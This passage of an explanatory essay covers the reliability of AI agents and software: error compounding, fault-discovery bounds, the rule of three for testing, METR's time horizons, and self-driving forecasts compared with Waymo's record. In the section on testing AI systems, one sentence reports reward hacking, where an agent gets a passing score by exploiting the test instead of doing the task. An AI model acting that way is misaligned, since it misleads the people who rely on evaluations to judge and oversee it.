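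The formula can underestimate how often jobs succeed, because errors often cluster. Suppose 5 percent of bookings involve an airline whose website is down. Every step of those bookings fails, and every step of the others works. The average success rate per step is still 95 percent, but 95 percent of 20-step bookings succeed, not the 36 percent the formula gives. Mungel warns that shared outages, such as a failed login service, will cause most failures unless engineers protect against them.

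Error recovery also changes the result greatly. Suppose the assistant notices a share *c* of its failed steps and retries each of those once. The success rate per step becomes *p* + (1 − *p*)*cp*. If *p* is 95 percent and the assistant notices 80 percent of its failures, the success rate is 98.8 percent per step and 79 percent over 20 steps. Unlimited retries would raise the 20-step rate only to 81 percent, because the assistant never retries the errors it doesn't notice. If it noticed every failure, a single retry of each failed step would raise the 20-step rate to 95 percent. This supports Cotra's view that the ability to notice and correct errors could improve reliability quickly.

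The calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first, and that the first did no damage. An assistant that has confused Birmingham in England with Birmingham in Alabama may well make the same mistake again. If it has already bought a non-refundable ticket, noticing the error won't get the money back.

### How long faults stay hidden

Developers often improve ordinary software by running it until it fails and then removing the fault responsible. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, calculated the highest average failure rate that this process should leave. They assumed that each fault causes failures at random at a constant average rate λ, that developers remove it after the first failure it causes, and that removing it does not affect the other faults.

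A fault with failure rate λ has probability e^(−λ*t*) of still being present after a period of use *t*, so its expected contribution to the system's failure rate is λe^(−λ*t*). The derivative of this with respect to λ is (1 − λ*t*)e^(−λ*t*), which is zero when λ = 1/*t*. The contribution is largest at that value, where it equals 1/(e·*t*), with e about 2.718. *N* faults together therefore contribute at most *N*/(e·*t*), whatever their individual rates.

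After 1,000 hours of use, the remaining faults that cause the most trouble are those that each produce a failure about once every 1,000 hours. More frequent faults have almost certainly shown up already, and rarer ones seldom cause trouble.

| Average time between failures from one fault | Chance it is still present after 1,000 hours | Expected failures per million hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 hours | 0.005% | 0.5 |
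| 1,000 hours | 37% | 368 |
| 10,000 hours | 90% | 90 |
| 100,000 hours | 99% | 10 |

A program that starts with 100 faults will have an expected failure rate of at most 100/(2.718 × 1,000) per hour after 1,000 hours of use, or about one failure every 27 hours. To lower that limit to one failure every 270 hours, the developers need 10,000 hours of use. Each tenfold improvement in the limit takes ten times as much total use.

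A program can do much better than the bound guarantees. It reaches the worst case only if all 100 faults have the same rate and the developers stop testing at exactly the wrong moment. Bishop and Bloomfield compared the bound with records from telephone exchange equipment, which sometimes ran more than ten times as long between failures as the bound required. The bound can also be too weak to be useful. With Koopman's 100,000 kinds of surprise, it allows a surprise every 27,000 miles after a billion miles of testing, even though the car could go a million miles between surprises before testing began.

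The guarantee gets weaker if some of its assumptions don't hold. If developers need to see a fault cause three failures before they can diagnose it, the bound triples. New kinds of use also expose faults that earlier use couldn't have revealed. The telephone equipment sometimes became less reliable after long use, apparently because the makers were installing it at new sites with different configurations. The same could happen to the travel assistant if its owner started selling train tickets.

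Progress can also be slower than one nine for every tenfold increase in use. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports tests of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew 11.7-fold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew only 3.7-fold. If that pattern continued, a tenfold gain in reliability would take about 80 times as much testing. These figures come from one program, although Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns consistently in their work. Bishop and Bloomfield's bound implies that such a steep slowdown can't continue forever if the number of faults is finite.

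### IBM's rarest faults

The best-known evidence on how rarely software faults appear comes from Edward Adams, who published a study of IBM software in 1984. He used customers' reports from 1975 to 1980, according to Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, reproduce the results for nine major products. Averaged over the products and grouped into tenfold bands, they look like this:

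| How often one user would meet the fault | Share of faults fixed | Share of failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every 1.6 to 5 years | 1.4% | 53.7% |
| Every 16 to 50 years | 7.7% | 31.0% |
| Every 160 to 500 years | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| Every 1,600 to 5,000 years | 61.6% | 2.9% |

About a third of the faults were in the rarest group, where a single user would encounter each fault once in 5,000 years. With 10,000 users, each would still cause two failures a year.

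A typical fix in the top row prevented about 800 times as many failures as a typical fix in the bottom row. Based on the finer groups in Cobb and Mills's table, fixing the fifth of the faults that cause failures most often would cut failures by 93 percent. Cutting the remaining failures by nearly 90 percent would require fixing another 47 percent of the faults. The second roughly tenfold reduction in failures therefore takes more than twice as many fixes as the first, and those faults also take longer to appear.

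The rarest third of the faults in Adams's data causes less than 1 percent of failures, so it hardly matters to most users of most programs. Ladkin concludes from the same data that testing can find only the faults behind two-thirds of failures, because a third of the faults are too rare to turn up. This confuses the share of faults with the share of failures. The rare faults could still matter a great deal in a car or a reactor, because Adams's table counts every failure equally, regardless of the harm it does. The table also leaves out any fault so rare that no customer had reported it.

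*Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2003) suggests why failure rates vary so much from fault to fault. A program's path branches repeatedly, and a fault can cause trouble only when the program reaches the code that contains it. If that code lies behind ten branches, each with a 50 percent chance of going the right way, the program reaches it about once in 1,000 runs. Multiplying many varied probabilities together tends to produce a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve.

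In a program of more than 10,000 lines written for the European Space Agency, the execution rates of different parts of the code fitted a log-normal distribution fairly well. If fault rates are log-normal too, the bound becomes two or three times less pessimistic for complex software. For a program with 100 faults and 1,000 hours of use, the guarantee might improve from one failure every 27 hours to one every 75. A tenfold better guarantee would still need ten times the use.

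### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, gives an account that sounds more encouraging. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), that "every single nine is the same amount of work". He said his team got through two or three nines in about five years, or roughly two years each. He wasn't sure of the number, and an impression from one project can't establish a general law.

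Each additional nine of reliability, meaning a tenfold cut in the failure rate, can require the same amount of repair work but ten times as much total use. Suppose each tenfold band of rates contains the same number of faults, such as 23 that appear every 100 to 1,000 hours and another 23 that appear every 1,000 to 10,000. Bishop and Bloomfield show that the failure rate then falls in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is total time in use. Each nine takes about 23 more fixes, but total use must grow tenfold for those faults to appear.

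Whether each nine also takes the same calendar time depends on how fast use grows. A company with 10 test cars, each driving 1,000 hours a year, collects 10,000 hours in its first year. With 90 cars in the second year and 900 in the third, its total reaches 100,000 hours and then a million, so it gains a nine a year. If it kept only the original 10 cars, going from 10,000 to 100,000 hours would take nine years, and going from there to a million would take another 90.

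If a company had ten times as many cars on the road and a tenth of the failure rate, its engineers would have about as many failures to investigate each year as before. The public would also see about as many accidents, even though each car had become much safer.

If all the faults have the same rate λ, each nine takes the same amount of use, because every additional 2.3/λ hours cuts the expected failure rate tenfold. For faults that each appear once every 1,000 hours, that is 2,300 hours per nine. In Adams's data, however, the rarer bands contained more faults, so both the repair work and the waiting would increase with each nine. Karpathy's rule looks like a reasonable middle case, and probably an optimistic one for software like IBM's.

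Digital products can scale up much faster than cars. Karpathy agreed with Patel that "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical. The travel assistant might go from 1,000 bookings a day to 10,000 within weeks if enough customers wanted it, but at one nine that would mean 1,000 wrong tickets a day. The builders of an email-drafting tool can gain plenty of experience at one nine because users catch its mistakes, but the builders of a surgical robot can't. Dangerous systems therefore need more nines, and their builders can't safely let the public find the early faults.

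### Fixing a system that learned its behaviour

Even in ordinary software, a fix can introduce new faults, which the discussion so far has left out. Cobb and Mills report that most of the failures Adams traced came from attempts to fix earlier failures. However, they were promoting a method of writing software that avoids debugging, and Adams himself made the milder claim that fixes can cause additional problems. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can do unlimited harm. They argue that after a fix to a safety-critical system, developers can regain confidence only by running the new version for a long time without a failure caused by the fix.

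Fixes are harder to contain in a neural network than in ordinary software because different behaviours share the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A programmer who corrects how a program handles the date line might change a few lines of code and check the parts that depend on them. Retraining a model on date-line trips changes weights it also uses for other trips, so it may start to get some of those wrong. In the extreme case, called catastrophic forgetting, a network trained on a new task loses its ability to do an old one. Developers can reduce the problem by mixing old examples into the new training data, but this gives less protection to behaviour the examples don't cover.

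Such regressions can limit how reliable a system gets. Suppose each round of retraining removes a tenth of the assistant's faults and adds five new ones. Starting from 100, the number of faults falls towards 50 and levels off, because at 50 each round adds as many faults as it removes. Further rounds would lower the number only if the developers removed a larger share of the faults or introduced fewer new ones.

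Retraining also weakens the evidence from earlier use, because a fault that retraining introduces can appear only in later use. If every retraining could alter any behaviour, an assistant retrained every 1,000 hours would have no better guarantee after 10,000 hours than after the first 1,000. Real models keep most of their behaviour, so the actual loss of evidence is smaller, but developers usually can't tell by inspecting the weights which behaviour has survived.

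Mungel recommends turning every incident into a test and running all the tests on each new version. He also suggests trying new versions on part of the traffic and switching back automatically if they do worse. The tests should catch the return of a known fault, but a new fault may go unnoticed until a customer encounters it. Some problems don't require retraining. For example, a few lines of ordinary code could stop the assistant from buying any ticket above a set price without approval.

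Developers also lack a clear way to count the faults in a learned system. Software engineers can estimate *N* from the number of lines of code and can usually point to the lines they changed to fix a fault. If an assistant mishandles a flight across the date line to Samoa and another to Fiji, that might be one fault or two, depending on whether training on the first trip also fixes the second. Developers may not know until they try. Without a value for *N*, the bound can't give a guarantee. Bishop and Bloomfield note that in the extreme case of infinitely many, infinitely small faults, testing and correction would leave the failure rate unchanged.

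### When a stronger model removes many faults at once

The same shared weights can also help. If the assistant gets date-line trips wrong because it hasn't learned how time zones work, a model that has learned this might handle Samoa, Fiji and every other such destination correctly, even those no customer has tried to book. The developers would have removed many faults without waiting for any of them to cause a failure. Neither Koopman's calculation nor the fault-discovery bound allows for this.

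The effect could be large. With 100,000 kinds of surprise, a billion miles of testing and fixing extended the distance between surprises by only 1 percent. A model that halved the chance of mishandling each kind would double the distance, and one that cut the chance by 90 percent would make it ten times as long, adding a nine of reliability.

Patel put a version of this argument to Karpathy. He said much of the time spent on self-driving went on basic perception and enough common sense to handle slightly unfamiliar situations, such as someone waving traffic down another road. Large language models and models that combine language with vision now provide these abilities "for free", he argued, so putting AI to work in a new field might be like taking an existing driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't convinced. He agreed that developers were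 getting more general intelligence in a single system, but said the models still made many mistakes and had many gaps.

Their disagreement is partly about what causes the remaining failures. A better general model should help when the assistant lacks an ability, such as reasoning about time zones. It won't supply an airline's unpublished refund rule, which the assistant has to look up or learn from experience. Stronger models therefore probably shorten the early part of the march more than the later part, when more of the remaining failures depend on local details. A new model can also introduce new faults, so it needs fresh testing to show that it is more dependable than the old one.

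A single cause can also make many copies of a system fail at once. When a power cut hit San Francisco in December 2025, hundreds of Waymo robotaxis stalled and blocked traffic across the city (Yoshida, *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*). Failure rates per mile don't reveal this risk, because they count hundreds of cars stopping at once the same as hundreds of separate stops spread over a year.

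To check whether a stronger model has acquired a general ability or only learned the known failures, developers can collect new rare cases after its training ends and test both the old and new versions on them. If the new version does better only on the known failures, its developers have fixed just those, and most of the rare cases remain unsolved.

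## How much testing does it take to show that a system is dependable?

The rarer a system's failures are, the longer it takes to collect evidence that it is dependable. A new model might remove most of the travel assistant's faults overnight, but its builders wouldn't know it had. An assistant that handles 1,000 bookings a day and gets 99.99 percent of them right has about an even chance of a perfect first week. One that fails twice as often still has about a one-in-four chance, so a perfect week is only weak evidence that an assistant is the more reliable of the two.

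### The rule of three

If each booking fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* bookings all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still plausible after a perfect run is the one that makes this chance 5 percent. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 30,000 bookings without a failure, the builders can say with 95 percent confidence that the assistant fails less than once in 10,000 bookings.

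Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of the rule because some were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. After 100 such operations, the true risk could still be as high as about 3 percent.

A single failure raises the number of test runs needed by more than half. If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance of at most one failure in *n* runs is about e^(−*m*)(1 + *m*), where *m* = *np*. That chance falls to 5 percent when *m* is 4.74, so the builders need about 47,000 bookings instead of 30,000.

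| Success rate to show | Runs with no failures | Runs with one failure | Runs with five failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 300 | 470 | 1,050 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 10,500 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 105,000 |
| 99.999% | 300,000 | 470,000 | 1,050,000 |

Good systems often fail these tests. An assistant that succeeds 99.99 percent of the time has only a 5 percent chance of completing 30,000 bookings without a failure, and even one that succeeds 99.999 percent of the time has only a 74 percent chance. To have a good chance of passing, a system therefore needs a failure rate almost ten times lower than the one its builders want to claim. If they plan for 47,000 bookings and allow one failure, the 99.999 percent assistant passes 92 percent of the time. They have to set that allowance before testing, though. If they plan for 30,000 bookings and extend the test to 47,000 only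 after a failure, the 99.99 percent assistant will pass nearly 8 percent of the time instead of 5.

Testers can also settle for less confidence. STAT T&E COE (2013), a US defence testing centre, describes a "three times rule" for a drone that must average at least 100 hours between failures. The testers fly it for 300 hours and accept it if it fails no more than once, which gives 80 percent confidence. A drone that averaged 200 hours between failures would still fail the test 44 percent of the time.

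### How many miles for a driverless car?

Kalra and Paddock applied similar arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation. In 2013, US road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

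The 275 million miles are a minimum, because they assume that nobody dies. If the cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers, developers need 11 billion miles, or 518 years with the same fleet, to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the cars are safer. If the cars are 5 percent safer, developers need 215 billion miles. The human death rate had also fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, so the benchmark could change during the test.

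Peter Bishop, who helped derive the fault-discovery bound, proposed an easier test in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), on a mailing list for safety engineers. He suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and airbags will still protect passengers when a computer drives. He estimated from Kalra and Paddock's graph that this would take about a million miles of driving, and their own figure for reported crashes is 1.6 million. Thomas (2016) replied that the test works only if the cars meet the same range of conditions as human drivers, and equally often. The test also assumes that a driverless car's crashes are no deadlier than a person's, but a car that often failed to see pedestrians at night could kill many people even if it rarely crashed.

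Another engineer on the list, Derek Jones, called the centuries of driving "just silly" because they assume only 100 cars. He pointed out that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would in 14 years cover 8.8 billion miles, the distance Kalra and Paddock had calculated for estimating the death rate to within 20 percent. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, answered that Kalra and Paddock were asking what developers can show before anyone allows large numbers of the cars onto the roads. Jones's fleet could exist only after someone had allowed it. Waymo likewise could collect its long mileage record only after launch.

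### When testing alone can't be enough

The death rate for human driving is about one per 3.7 million hours, assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour. Aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours is around 270 times as strict. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a system allowed to fail on one in a billion ten-hour missions. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing, so engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

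Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also considered whether developers could extrapolate from the faults they had already fixed. They used data from an experiment on six programs. In one, the chance of failure per input dropped from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent as the programmers removed bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

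Systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly are an exception. If a system makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls from 1.1 million years to about 16 months. The travel assistant is closer to this case than to a flight computer, because its builders can run thousands of simulated bookings at once. But Butler and Finelli note that testers must also check whether each answer is right, which can take far longer than running the program.

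Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking how much a test without failures should change a reasonable person's confidence in a system. Strigini recalls that the flying done before a new airliner's certification "added almost nothing" to what its makers could already claim.

Prior evidence can greatly reduce the testing needed when the target is less extreme. Suppose the builders of the travel assistant are sure that it fails either once in 1,000 bookings or once in 100,000, and think the two equally likely. After 3,000 bookings without a failure, they should be 95 percent sure of the better rate. Under the rule of three, they would need 300,000. If they had started out only 10 percent sure of the better rate, the same 3,000 bookings would bring them to 68 percent. If they had also considered a rate of one in 10,000, the 3,000 bookings would have been only weak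 evidence against it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using such prior knowledge openly because it is "better to be candid than conservative". That is good advice if the knowledge is real, but a company with a launch date has a motive to choose optimistic priors.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini found that their basic message still held after twenty years, while some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was required to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for the Sizewell B reactor two decades earlier. They also objected to being credited with a fixed numerical limit on the dependability anyone can show, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. In *The Utility and Practicality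 of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Ashmore argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

### Why a test run of an AI system counts for less

The rule of three assumes that the test cases are a fair sample of real use, but AI tests often aren't. The research group METR measures how well AI agents do long tasks, mostly in software. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. Even small differences in wording can matter, so Rabanser and colleagues rerun tasks with the request rephrased, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". If the travel assistant's tests leave out 1 percent of real bookings, and the assistant gets half of those wrong, it could pass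 30,000 tests without a failure and still succeed only 99.5 percent of the time in service.

Repeated runs of one task are not independent either. METR ran an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 several times on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. In the extreme case, if an agent always got the same result on the same task, running 100 tasks 300 times each would give 30,000 runs but only 100 independent trials. If all of them succeeded, the upper bound on the failure rate from the rule of three would be 3 percent, not 0.01 percent.

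Grading errors matter more as failures become rarer. A grader that wrongly rejects one good booking in 1,000 would flag about 30 good bookings in a test of 30,000. If the assistant fails once in 10,000 bookings, the test would include only about three true failures, and someone would have to check every flag to find them. Wrongly accepting bad bookings is worse. If the grader misses half of the failures at random, the builders need twice as many runs, but if it never detects one kind of failure, no amount of testing will reveal it. METR uses both software and human reviewers to look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task.

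Updates weaken the evidence from earlier runs. If the builders counted each old run as a fifth of a new one, their 30,000 clean bookings would be worth 6,000, leaving 24,000 to go. That fraction is a judgement about how much the update changed. Although the builders can rerun stored tests quickly, they can't replay months of dealing with real customers.

Frequent updates also give a system more chances to pass by luck. If ten successive versions all fail on average once in 10,000 bookings, each has a 5 percent chance of passing a test of 30,000 bookings without a failure. The chance that at least one passes is 40 percent, even though none is better than the others.

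### Why METR doesn't publish a 99 percent time horizon

METR reports time horizons, which are the task lengths, measured in human working time, at which it predicts an agent will succeed at a given rate. It publishes them for 50 and 80 percent success but not for 99 percent. One reason is that it would need many more tasks. By the rule of three, showing 99 percent success directly at a single task length would take about 300 different tasks with no failures, and METR describes its suite for all lengths as "over a hundred" tasks. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and harder to time people on reliably.

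METR's other reason is that its choice of method, or a few broken tasks, would affect the results much more. If a bug makes one task in 100 impossible to pass, an agent that fails 1 percent of the working tasks appears to fail about 2 percent. The same bug would barely change an estimate of the 50 percent horizon.

METR expects the 99 percent horizon to follow a similar trend, because the trends at 50 and 80 percent are very similar. This is a reasonable guess, but a system that succeeds 99 percent of the time fails only one-twentieth as often as one that succeeds 80 percent of the time. Butler and Finelli warned against assuming that a model that fits at moderate reliability will still fit at much higher levels.

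### What can replace some of the testing

Staged release lets developers collect evidence while limiting the harm. After *n* uses without a failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 3/*n*, so another *n* uses should cause no more than about three failures on average. A developer who doubles the total number of uses at each stage keeps the expected number of failures per stage under that limit, as long as no failures occur and the system doesn't change. Increasing the total tenfold in one stage could cause about 27 failures. A travel firm can tolerate three wrong tickets while it learns how reliable its system is, but staged release isn't enough when three failures could mean three deaths, or when even one failure would be too severe.

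Kalra and Paddock suggest pilot studies, with liability shared among developers, insurers, the government and consumers, and regulations that change as results come in. Littlewood and Strigini mention setting looser requirements early in a system's life, and say this should be an open decision about acceptable risk. Strigini notes that early release raises an ethical question about moving risk between future users and current ones.

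Staged release also requires someone to count failures properly, and complaints are a poor measure of how often failures occur. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators handle side effects discovered after approval. In their guidance, regulators advise against estimating frequency from voluntary reports and recommend the rule of three instead, although this can make a side effect seem more common than it is.

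Simulation allows far more test runs at lower cost. Littlewood and Strigini agree that faster computers have made very extensive testing feasible, but say the main doubt is then whether the simulator and the grader are right. Even a billion simulated miles won't show how a car reacts to something missing from the simulator.

Redundancy can make a system more dependable without making its dependability much easier to show. Butler and Finelli consider three separately written programs that vote on each answer. If each fails once in a million runs and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Engineers therefore have to measure joint failures directly, which takes as much testing as it would without redundancy.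 Two copies of the same AI model would probably share even more of their mistakes.

Littlewood and Strigini see advantages in pairing a complex system with a simpler one that may have no faults. The travel assistant's price cap, a few lines of ordinary code, could be the simpler system. If tests show that the assistant tries to overspend on at most one booking in 1,000, and engineers are 99 percent sure that the cap has no faults, the chance of overspending on any one booking is at most one in 100,000, provided the two estimates are independent. The cap does not prevent other errors, such as booking the wrong city.

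Safety engineers often combine evidence from tests, design, simulation and past use into one argument that a system is dependable. The US National Academies recommend starting from explicit claims about dependability, because even an organisation with an excellent process can produce seriously flawed software. However, Littlewood and Strigini found in 1993 that for some of the most critical systems, the combined evidence fell short of the requirement, often by several orders of magnitude.

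Many AI products have much easier targets. If the travel assistant only drafts itineraries for customers to check, a 99 percent success rate may be enough. Its builders could show that with 300 drafts without an error, which would take less than a day at 1,000 requests a day.

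## What happened to forecasts for self-driving cars and other AI products?

Driverless cars must be much more reliable than an assistant that drafts itineraries, because a single failure can kill someone. Companies have been promising driverless cars by particular dates since about 2012, and have missed most of the best-known ones. But Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, now gives more than half a million rides a week with nobody at the wheel.

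### Demos from 1987 to 2016

Cars drove themselves in demos long before companies promised dates for self-driving cars. At a 1987 conference, the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns announced that a vehicle had driven itself at 90 kilometres an hour on an autobahn near Munich. Later demos were longer or more difficult, but each left out something a taxi has to deal with.

| Year | Demo | What made it easier than running a taxi |
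| --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | A Carnegie Mellon University minivan steers itself for 98% of a drive from Pittsburgh to San Diego | Researchers on board worked the pedals |
| 2004 | In a desert race run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, the best vehicle covers about 7 miles of more than 140 | No traffic |
| 2005 | Five vehicles finish DARPA's 132-mile desert course | No traffic |
| 2007 | Six vehicles finish DARPA's urban course | A closed air base, with hired drivers as the traffic |
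| About 2014 | A Google car takes Andrej Karpathy around Palo Alto without a mistake | A single trip close to the company's base |
| 2016 | A Tesla drives itself across Silicon Valley in a company video | A route mapped in advance, and several attempts |

The Carnegie Mellon minivan steered itself for 98 percent of its trip, which is close to two nines (99 percent). That figure covered only steering, and people still had to steer for about 50 miles. According to the opening caption of Tesla's video, the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Ashok Elluswamy, who ran the company's Autopilot software, testified in 2022 that drivers had taken over during test runs and that one car had hit a fence while trying to park.

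The length of the last stretch depends on which demo you start from. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, 25 years after the Carnegie Mellon drive, 13 years after the urban race and about six years after Karpathy's 2014 trip. That trip is the fairest starting point because it took place on public streets in ordinary traffic. Karpathy told Patel that he came away from it thinking the product was very close.

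### Promises and outcomes

A delay ratio is the time it took to fulfill a promise, divided by the time its maker allowed. A promise kept on time has a ratio of 1. The ratios below use whole calendar years. For promises not yet fulfilled, the time taken runs to 2026, so the final ratios will be higher.

| Made | Who | Promise | Due | Outcome | Delay ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people can ride in self-driving cars | 2017 | 2020, in Phoenix | 1.6 |
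| 2015 | Chris Urmson, Google | Driverless cars so common that his son needs no licence | 2020 | Not yet | Over 2.2 |
| 2015 | Elon Musk, Tesla | "Complete autonomy" | 2017 | Not by mid-2026 | Over 5.5 |
| 2017 | Musk | Owners can safely sleep in a moving Tesla | 2019 | Not by mid-2026 | Over 4.5 |
| 2017 | General Motors | Robotaxis on a large scale in big cities | 2019 | Never | None |
| 2019 | Musk | A million Teslas that need nobody's attention | 2020 | Not by mid-2026 | Over 7 |
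| 2024 | Waymo | Two more US cities | 2025 | 2025 | 1 |
| 2025 | Waymo | From five US cities to ten | 2026 | 2026 | 1 |

Only three of these promises have come true, with an average ratio of 1.2. That average understates the delays because it leaves out the five worst cases. The same delay also produces a higher ratio when the promised time is shorter. Brin was three years late and scores 1.6, but someone who promised a car within a year and delivered it three years late would score 4.

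General Motors made its promise on behalf of Cruise, its self-driving subsidiary. Cruise was the first company with a regular driverless service in the centre of a major city, San Francisco, according to *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and the company was not fully open about the incident. General Motors suspended the service late that year and disbanded Cruise in December 2024.

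Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. In October Musk said the Austin fleet would grow to 500 by the end of the year, but by November he was promising only to double it. In mid-2026, Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that all of Tesla's taxis still had a person inside or following in a chase car. Brooks is a long-standing critic of Musk, but Tesla would be far short of a million cars even by a more favorable account.

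Musk's dates were also promotional, and they helped to sell cars. Brooks notes that many buyers paid cash for self-driving software because they expected their cars to soon earn money as taxis.

Other executives' forecasts were not much more accurate. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions that executives were making in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his reading none of those has come true. He chose the predictions to show how strong the hype was, so they aren't a representative sample. Waymo kept its recent promises to add a few cities a year, which attracted less attention.

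In 2018 Waymo made deals for up to 82,000 vehicles from Chrysler and Jaguar, but its whole fleet in November 2026 was 4,488 cars, about 5 percent of that. Outsiders who extrapolated Waymo's growth also overestimated it. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* noted that weekly rides had risen from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and projected a million by early 2026. By November 2026, weekly rides had only about doubled from the April 2025 level.

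### Which definitions make the forecasts come true

Brin's forecast either was exactly right or is still unfulfilled after 14 years, depending on what counts as a self-driving car that ordinary people can use.

| What counts | First year | Delay ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selected members of the public ride with a safety driver on board | 2017 | 1.0 |
| Anyone in part of a city can ride with nobody at the wheel | 2020 | 1.6 |
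| The same, but with no remote staff to help the car | Not yet | Over 2.8 |
| A car can drive itself anywhere, in any conditions | Not yet | Over 2.8 |

A Level 5 car could drive itself under all conditions, but IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) confirms that no such car exists. Waymo's cars are Level 4, which means they do all the driving without supervision, but only under certain conditions.

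The second definition is the best one for a deployment milestone. Karpathy prefers a stricter test, that people no longer need to get a driving licence, and he says self-driving is not close to meeting it. But his test mostly measures how widely the cars have spread.

Urmson's forecasts show why the first service and widespread use need separate dates. He had earlier given 2020 as the date for driverless cars. In 2019, after leaving Google to run the self-driving company Aurora, he said they would join the roads gradually over the next 30 to 50 years. But in other interviews from the same period, which readers quoted to Brooks, he also expected small deployments within five years. Waymo opened its public service in 2020, so his forecast of the first service was, if anything, too cautious.

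### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. The rate of crashes that caused a serious injury or death was 95 percent lower.

Waymo made these comparisons itself, and they depend on some adjustments. About a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the rate for human drivers to compensate. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74 percent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that Waymo's cars also often travel empty, so fewer people can get hurt. Empty cars can't explain, however, why Waymo's cars injured 93 percent fewer pedestrians.

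The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, independently reached a similar conclusion. It reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles. The reduction in crashes was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco. IIHS could not assess any other company because only Waymo discloses how far its cars drive without a human driver.

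Waymo's total is now close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock gave as the least a fleet would need to show that it matches the human death rate. But Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, points out in an interview for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that the cars and their software have kept changing. He adds that robotaxis must be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. An 82 percent reduction is less than one order of magnitude, or about three-quarters of a nine.

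The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo had its worst recent trouble. The company began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. It stopped them nationwide in May 2026, after cars drove into construction zones, and brought them back gradually from late July. Between 1 October and 9 November, its cars were involved in eleven more incidents in closed lanes, according to recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One car briefly drove onto the shoulder as it tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

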